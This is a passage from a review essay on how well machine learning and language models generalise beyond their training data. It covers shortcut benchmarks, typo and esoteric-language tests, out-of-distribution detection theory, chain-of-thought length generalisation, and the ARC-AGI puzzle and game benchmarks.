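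A more serious criticism is that the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data may reflect the choice of test sets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a test can reveal a harmful shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in it. Models that rely more on the shortcut will then do better on familiar data and worse on the test, so the two accuracies should not rise together. This is what happens on Coloured MNIST, where relying on colour helps in training and hurts at test. Salaudeen and colleagues show that the two accuracies do rise together on most leading benchmarks, and they call those benchmarks misspecified for studying shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting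 collapsed lungs. Many of its training images of the condition included a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that looks for tubes would miss the patients who still need one.

Averaging over a test set can also hide such failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* examined widely used shifted test sets on which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are linearly related overall, and found coherent subsets where that relation breaks down. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a negative relation between the two accuracies on a version of Coloured MNIST by adding enough wrong labels to the training data. The effect disappeared when training stopped before the network had memorised those labels.

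This criticism also affects how DomainBed's result should be interpreted. If relying on shortcuts lowers test accuracy in few of its collections, methods for removing shortcuts had little chance to show a benefit. The result is still a good reason to be cautious about claims of general robustness, but it is weak evidence about whether these methods help in cases like the chest tube.

### Altered versions of known problems

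For language models, a common test is to change a familiar problem in a way that should not affect its difficulty. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. The 2024 models it tested were less accurate when only the numbers changed, and their accuracy fell by up to 65% when the problem included one extra clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites other 2024 findings that some models did up to 8% worse on newly written problems in the style of a popular school-maths test, and that reordering the options in a multiple-choice exam cut accuracy by up to 13%.

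More recently, *At the Edge of Understanding*, cited earlier as an example of a controlled shift, added typos to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With one typo in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, from 91.3% to 86.5%. The best model lost the fewest percentage points, but the number of wrong answers rose by 40% to 55% in all three. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. All three models are small, and larger ones may well lose less.

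Altered problems are useful because each can be compared with its original, but a drop in performance can have at least two causes. The model may have memorised the original wording, or it may have a general method that is easily disturbed. To check for memorisation, the typo experiment included a version of the exam designed to be free of leaked questions. The drops there were similar but somewhat smaller, so memorisation probably explains part of the effect but not most of it. A typo can also remove information needed to answer the question, which makes some loss unavoidable.

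### Rare programming languages

Sharma and Chopra built EsoLang-Bench to test a larger shift that leaves the underlying problem unchanged. It has 80 programming problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asks for each solution in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a strip of memory cells, Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. All five languages can express any algorithm that Python can. On GitHub, they counted 684,596 projects tagged with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare. A solution counts only if it passes all six tests.

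The March 2026 project page for *EsoLang-Bench* reported scores of about 90% in Python and 3.8% in the esoteric languages. In the revised paper, the top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%. The five models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each received the language's documentation. In the esoteric languages, they solved only problems from the easiest level. Giving them three worked examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. Drawing eight samples instead of one raised GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98, a language written on a two-dimensional grid, only from 5.0% to 8.8%, and the score in Whitespace stayed at zero.

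GPT-5.4's errors differed between languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its attempts were not valid programs. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its code was valid, and the most common error was that the program did the wrong thing, often because of a small mistake in translating a sensible algorithm.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported very different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave models the same problems in four of the languages, but in a harness that let the models edit files, run programs as often as they liked, and submit up to three answers per problem. Two models were tested in both studies. The table shows the percentage of the 80 problems each one solved with the best of the original prompting methods and as an agent.

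| Language | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompted | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck directly. They wrote Python programs to generate it, and corrected those programs instead. Claude Opus 4.6 once wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed, and then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the 5 it had solved with at most five rounds of feedback, so being able to run and revise code freely probably also helped a lot.

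Weaker agents gained almost nothing from a written description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description, but it solved 64 when given a small library of working Python helpers that contained no solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the library, so not every model could make much use of it.

The March scores measured the models under particular conditions, so they did not establish a limit on what those models could do. The agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one and using an interpreter to find their mistakes. This is encouraging for self-improvement in areas where results can be checked easily and reliably. It is less informative about areas without such checks, or about problems for which no familiar method exists, because every algorithm in the benchmark was easy for these models in Python.

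Rarity is also confounded with difficulty, because these languages are awkward by design. A person fluent in Python would presumably do badly at first too. The languages are also not strictly outside the support of the training data, which almost certainly includes some Brainfuck code.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these tests require known correct answers. Deployed models and the judges in self-improvement loops also need a way to flag unfamiliar inputs before anyone knows the correct answer. This task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

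The simplest detector of out-of-distribution inputs uses the probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes. The classifier computes a score sᵢ for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). If the largest probability is below a threshold, the detector flags the input. This often works, because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce less confident predictions. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of −5 and −10. An input that matches neither class well can therefore still get a confident prediction.

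Other detectors measure distance in feature space, the space of the network's internal descriptions, often using the Mahalanobis distance. If the descriptions of a class's familiar examples have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance from a new description z to that class is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ). This measures distance relative to the spread of the familiar data. A point 5 units from the mean is unremarkable in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but very unusual where it is 1. The detector flags inputs that are far from every class.

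An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that relies on a network's features also relies on the network's shortcuts. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested classifiers on OOD images that shared a misleading feature with the training data. For example, it tested a hair-colour classifier that associated colour with sex on images of bald men. In one experiment, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors wrongly accepted 37% of ordinary OOD images and 74% of those with the misleading feature.

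For language models, *At the Edge of Understanding* uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In the small model trained on stories without typos, the number of active features grew almost steadily with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The study combines two signs of unfamiliarity into an "energy score",

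F = (reconstruction error) / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median error on familiar data, zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is how often it was active on the training examples. A feature that was active half the time adds nothing, and one that was active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 times its strength. A high score therefore means that the autoencoder describes the state badly, or needs rare features to describe it.

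Putting typos in half the words raised the average energy score from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in 20% of words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text, so they reflect a gradual transition but would often misclassify a single passage. They were still useful for choosing training data, because fine-tuning on high-scoring passages made the model better at reading text with typos than fine-tuning on low-scoring ones. For the same passages, the energy score had almost no correlation with Mahalanobis distance or the model's own uncertainty (absolute correlations below 0.09), even though all three are supposed to measure unfamiliarity. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

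Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data in every case. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the best available rule as the data grow. It must do so at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration. No algorithm can meet this standard when the combinations include ones in which the two distributions overlap.

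An algorithm that learns to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from familiar data alone can fall well short of the best rule, however much data it has. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs fall in a region A, and half of the inputs in use are OOD. If the OOD inputs are all outside A, the best rule accepts inputs in A as familiar and makes no errors. If they are all inside A, the best rule rejects inputs in A and makes errors on 5% of all inputs, while accepting them would mean errors on 50%. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to treat A the same way in both, and in at least one of them it does much worse than the best rule.

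Ruling out overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, if the set of inputs is finite, the learner can see nearly all the familiar ones and reject the rest, but if it is infinite, an unseen input could be familiar or OOD. Their positive results cover more limited situations, such as OOD images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement that a single convergence rate hold for all distributions. This turns several of the negative results positive, but some remain negative even without overlap.

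A self-improvement loop can't rely on a general-purpose detector to flag candidates that its judge is unfit to assess, but designers can build detectors for particular kinds of novelty if they make the right assumptions about them.

### When the training data is unknown

Most of the methods above assume that the tester knows the training distribution, but outsiders don't know it for leading language models. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the training data, and a high score may come from memory. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* raises this possibility for SWE-bench, where models have scored nearly 100% at repairing real software.

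A test set can contain no copies of training examples and still not be OOD. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classic image tests were OOD for models trained on ImageNet, but that training sets gathered from the whole web may already include the test domains.

Leaving out a category that matters to people doesn't guarantee that a model has to extrapolate, even when researchers know the training data exactly. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2025) held out whole groups of materials, such as all those containing a certain element. Many models predicted the properties of the held-out groups well, but most of those materials lay in regions that the training data covered densely. The models did poorly on the groups that were outside those regions,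 and more training data helped little or made the predictions worse.

Testers have two main defences against contamination. A time-split test uses only material published after the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench does this for programming, and has to keep adding new problems because each new generation of models has later training data. A private test keeps its questions unpublished, as ARC-AGI does with some of its puzzles. Running a private test on a company's servers still reveals the questions to that company, and outsiders can't check the questions for errors. EsoLang-Bench publishes its problems and tests, and relies instead on its esoteric programming languages having almost no commercial value. That protection could weaken if companies start to care about the score.

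Both defences make it less likely that a model has seen the answer, but they don't make the question unfamiliar. A programming problem written last week may need only a technique that appears in thousands of older solutions. To show that a model has generalised beyond its training data, a tester also needs evidence of how much the problem differs from that data, which is usually missing for commercial models. Previously unsolved problems are a partial exception, though the data may have contained the ideas needed to solve them.

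## Combining known steps in new ways and at greater length

Most new solutions reuse known steps. A new proof usually applies familiar lemmas in an order nobody has tried, and a new program mostly calls existing functions. A self-improvement loop could therefore go well beyond its past data using only familiar steps, if its model can combine steps it learned separately, which is called compositional generalisation. If the new combinations are longer than any in the training data, the model also needs length generalisation.

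Early neural networks were poor both at combining known steps in new ways and at solving longer problems. In 2018, Lake and Baroni published SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "walk twice" that a network must translate into actions. Networks trained on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in many combinations, nearly always failed on commands like "jump twice". In 2022, Anil and colleagues found that language models given ordinary fine-tuning did badly on problems longer than their training examples, whatever the size of the model. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that models' accuracy on multi-digit multiplication and other many-step tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. They argued that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of following a general method.

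### How errors compound

A model can fail at a long chain of steps even when it knows every step. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, all T steps are correct with probability pᵀ. A 100-step chain then succeeds 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step, and 90% of the time at 99.9%. The same improvement raises the length at which a chain has an even chance of success from about 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in step accuracy can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish, even if the gains look unimpressive on short tests.

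This arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that a verifier checks each step and the model may retry a failed step once. At 99% reliability, both attempts fail with probability 0.01², or 0.0001, so all 100 steps succeed 99% of the time. If the check comes from a judge that misses one error in ten but never rejects a correct step, the success rate falls to 90%. Nearly all the remaining failures are errors the judge missed, so more retries would hardly help.

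Checking only the final result is much less efficient than checking each step, because each retry repeats the whole chain. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a system would need about 2.7 attempts on average to complete 100 steps, but about 23,000 to complete 1,000. If a verifier checked every step and the system could retry each failed step once, a single run of 1,000 steps would succeed about 90% of the time.

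However, real errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a step may get it wrong on every retry. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on, partly because models make more mistakes when their context already contains some. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

### The 2025 dispute over written reasoning

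Two studies in 2025 used controlled tasks to argue that chain-of-thought reasoning generalises much less than it seems to. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, so the researchers knew the whole training distribution. The models learned two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The problems required two operations in a row.

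The models solved every problem of the kinds they had trained on. When they were trained on three of the four possible two-step chains and tested on the fourth, they solved 0.01% of the problems. Their written steps in that test were all correct, but the final answers were wrong. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four.

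Two larger pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, showed similar trends after fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that a model can write correct steps without using them properly. But a model trained on three chains built from two operations has little need to learn the operations as separate parts. Adding examples of the missing chain, about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, was enough for the models to generalise quickly.

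In the other study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens.

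On easy puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. As puzzles neared the size at which reasoning models failed, these models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped.

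*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, argues that some of these failures had nothing to do with reasoning. Some of the River Crossing tests had six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and these puzzles have no solution. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for 13 Hanoi disks needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials.

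Including impossible puzzles was a mistake, but output limits explain only part of the collapse. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Models still began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, most models collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

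Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks also tests a different ability from listing the moves. A model may have memorised the recursive solution, which appears in many textbooks, but to list the moves it has to keep track of the disks. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure that second ability. A self-improving system doesn't have this restriction and can write and run a program, as agents did when they solved Brainfuck problems by writing Python programs that generated the code.

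### Does a collapse mean that reasoning has failed?

Accuracy can fall suddenly even when a model keeps using the same method. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

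Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different kind of error. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier tokens in its context. They suggest that small inaccuracies in these weights add up as the context grows, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to the data: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

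accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were the same 63%, it would be 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Accumulating noise can therefore leave accuracy near perfect over a long range of lengths and then make it fall steeply, with no change in the method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with three 2025 models and about 200,000 prompts. Their version of the Tower of Hanoi included an explicit rule for choosing the disk to move, so the models did not have to work out a strategy. Accuracy still collapsed, roughly along the predicted curve. Attention noise is thus a plausible alternative explanation to a collapse of reasoning, though the fit doesn't prove it, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many shapes.

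The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It fitted well again when the prompt prescribed a single method. The theory also suggested that labelling each digit with its place would reduce errors by making the digit easier for the model to find. With these labels, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

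There is little evidence about newer models on these puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report abrupt declines in accuracy, often of more than 50%, and take the abruptness as a sign that the models rely on pattern matching. The Hanoi arithmetic shows why that inference is weak. The six models also differ greatly in strength. The best models of late 2026 are newer than all six and may well fail only at much larger sizes. Models that can run code also have an easier way to solve such puzzles.

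### Chain of thought as one step used repeatedly

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound much like the one for domain adaptation, based on the distance between the training and test distributions of whole problems. If no test chain occurs in the training data, the bound is vacuous, so it does not imply that the models will fail on new chains.

A more useful bound comes from comparing the individual steps. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, treat a chain of thought as one learned function that the model applies T times. At each step, the function reads the current state, which is the text the model has to work from, and writes the next k tokens. The training data contain examples of single steps but no complete solutions to the target task. Liang and colleagues prove that

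R_target ≤ (B k / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

where R_target is the expected loss on the final answer, Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i, and B is the largest possible loss.

The proof is based on the first mistake in a chain. Up to that point, the model works from correct states, so its step losses apply. If the model's preferred token is wrong, the right token has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2 on that token and at least (ln 2)/k on average over the step. The first mistake can therefore occur at step i in at most a fraction kRᵢ/ln 2 of cases. Adding these fractions limits the chance of any mistake, and multiplying the sum by the maximum loss B gives the bound. With one token per step, an expected loss of 0.001 on each step and 100 steps, the chance of any mistake is at most about 14%.

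The multiplier Bk/ln 2 doesn't depend on the number of steps, but the sum of the step losses usually grows with it, so errors still compound. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which this growth is unavoidable. Using the same function for every step reduces the number of examples needed for learning. With n examples of each step, the part of the bound due to limited data grows in proportion to √(T/n), whereas analysing each step separately would make it grow in proportion to T.

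These guarantees depend on two main assumptions. The steps in the new task must come from the same distributions as the steps in training, or the bound gains an extra term for each step whose distribution has shifted. The state must also contain everything the next step needs.

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues built Atom-Task, in which a model applies a given list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, swapping certain letters, doubling every letter, removing repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on roughly 5,000 steps in each condition. The table shows the percentage of new problems the model solved.

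| Training chains | Written steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

When it wrote out its steps, the model generalised to chains three times as long as those it had trained on, but its reliability per step fell. For the model trained on three-step chains, the scores correspond to an accuracy of 99.8% per step on three-step problems and 97.5% on nine-step ones. Longer problems have longer lists of operations and often longer strings, so their steps probably came from a slightly different distribution from the training steps.

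The model could also combine an operation it had practised only in single steps with others it had practised in chains. It solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems of this kind, depending on the operation. This is much better than the near-total failure Zhao and colleagues found, perhaps because more operations and more varied chains made it easier to learn each operation as a separate part.

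Explicit state tracking mattered more as the chains grew longer. In the standard format, every written step repeats the current string and the operations still to come. Without this information, the model has to work out the current state from text further back. When Liang and colleagues left it out, average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems, while on seven-step problems it fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

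The same study tested fine-tuning on school word problems, using 30,000 problems from a related collection for training and GSM8K for testing. Training with worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 64.4% to 79.2%, while training on answers alone lowered it to 19.4%. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer had almost no effect. This is only weak evidence of generalisation, because the training and test problems were closely related.

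Atom-Task also lists the operations for the model to carry out, so the model never has to choose them. Five operations allow nearly two million different nine-step chains, and in a discovery problem the system would have to find the useful ones. The theory covers only the execution of a chain and excludes search and reinforcement learning.

### Harder problems, new combinations and new approaches

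New mathematics may require other kinds of generalisation besides combining known methods. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds. Exploratory generalisation applies a familiar method to harder problems of the same type, such as finding the common divisors of larger numbers. Compositional generalisation combines methods that the model learned separately. Transformative generalisation replaces a familiar method with a different one, for example when there are too many cases to list and the solution needs a symmetry argument.

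*OMEGA* uses templates to generate training and test problems for each kind. Leading models of the time became much less accurate as the problems grew more complex. Further training on the templates clearly improved exploratory generalisation in Qwen models, but brought limited gains in compositional generalisation and little or none in transformative generalisation. This order fits the theory of Liang and colleagues, since harder problems of a familiar type mostly reuse learned steps, while a new approach may need steps or plans that the training never covered. The results cover only one kind of training on 2025 models, so they do not set a limit for later ones.

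Training can also target general forms of reasoning. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on larger models' solutions to abstract puzzles that require no knowledge of the world. The deduction puzzles required finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, the induction puzzles finding the next number in a sequence, and the abduction puzzles working backwards from a conclusion to facts that would explain it.

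Performance on realistic tasks in ordinary language, including detective stories and fact-checking, rose by up to 14.6 percentage points. Deduction transferred best and abduction least. Training on deduction improved another form of reasoning in 12 of 16 set-ups, compared with 7 of 16 for induction. Both models did better on detective stories, which mainly require abduction, after training on deduction than after training on abduction.

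The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the evidence that abstract training can transfer. For Qwen3-8B, the best average scores on the realistic tasks were 70.1% after training on deduction, 69.5% after induction and 69.3% after abduction. The training also used only one type of puzzle for each form of reasoning, so the advantage may come from logical formulas rather than from deduction in general.

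Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained a small Qwen model to write a general rule from a few solved examples before it received the question. A second, fixed model applied the rule, and its accuracy helped determine the first model's reward. On out-of-distribution tasks, accuracy rose from 53.3% with examples alone to 63.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 55.6%. Asking the untrained model to write a rule first lowered accuracy to 38.3%, so stating a rule helped only after the model had learned to find good ones.

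## Learning unfamiliar tasks at test time

A model can solve a task unlike anything in its training data if it learns the task while working on it. Researchers call this learning at test time, meaning after ordinary training has finished. The agents that wrote Brainfuck through Python learned a little this way when they ran their code and corrected the mistakes. Other systems adjust their weights to the new task or keep notes on what they have tried. A self-improvement loop that learned quickly from a few trials would depend less on whether its past data contained the right changes.

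### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

The best-known tests of this ability come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes the alternative, skill-acquisition efficiency, as how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a range of tasks, allowing for how hard it is to generalise to them. By this measure, if two systems end up equally good at an unfamiliar game, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less practice and knew less about such games beforehand.

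Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts. In a made-up example, each first grid has a shape above a horizontal grey line, and the second grid adds the shape's mirror image below the line. In the test grid the line is vertical, so the mirror image belongs beside the shape. A solver that had learned to draw the shape upside down below itself would fit every demonstration but fail the test.

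Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, and the rules need only ideas that children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects and counting (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. An average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version.

### Weights, programs and notes

In test-time training, a system fine-tunes a pretrained network on the demonstrations of a single puzzle, often adding altered copies as extra examples, and then predicts the missing grid. All the top teams in the 2024 competition used some form of test-time adaptation, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the prize-winning entry scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

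Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which uses no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts a tiny network of 76,000 weights from random values and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. That score is low by current standards, but the network had never been trained on another puzzle, so the result is good evidence that a system that prefers short descriptions can sometimes find the right rule from a handful of examples.

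A second approach is to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The system runs each candidate on the demonstrations and revises or discards the ones that fail. A program that passes may still be wrong, as the upside-down rule shows, so the choice among passing programs still depends on an inductive bias. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program search that uses no neural network and prefers programs that compress the data well. The search scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle.

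Language models can also learn without changing their weights, because everything in the context affects the next output. The context is limited, so agents often save what they learn to files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that combines notes and programs. On ARC-AGI-2, several copies of an open model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of actions. It then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the context fills up.

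Frieder's system does not train its weights on the test games. Its best entries ran without internet access on at most four graphics processors and scored 87.22 for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 for ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices, including model compression and, in one entry per benchmark, reinforcement learning on the agents' earlier attempts.

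### Scores on the grid puzzles

Language models improved slowly on ARC-AGI-1, then very suddenly. In a December 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, but not on the test puzzles.

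A team from NVIDIA, which combined test-time training with a large number of synthetic puzzles, won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24.03% on the private puzzles. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so these gains did not come from calling a large commercial model during the test. Commercial models had also improved, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

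### Games without instructions

The grid puzzles come with examples, but in ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, the solver has to obtain them by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell, but is not told the rules or the aim.

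In the public game ls20, the player has three lives and must move a block through a maze to a marked exit. The exit opens only if the pattern the player carries matches the one shown there, and certain cells in the maze change the carried pattern. Later levels combine more of these mechanisms. Random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. The designers deliberately made the first level of each game easy, but required that random play win each later level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

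The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, its score for that level is

S = (h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. With five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so an agent that finishes only the first three levels, with twice the baseline number of actions, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25, or 10% for the game. Only actions in the game count. The agent can reason or run its own programs for as long as it likes between moves.

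A human score of 100% is a demanding standard because the baseline for each level is the upper-median result among only the testers who completed it. Ten people tried each game, and the designers could keep a game if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%.

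The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and deliberately out of distribution relative to the public ones. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often correctly identified an action's local effect but built a false theory of the game around it.

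The table shows selected results from the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models through their makers' servers. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes between requests. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model (month of 2026) | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter, % |
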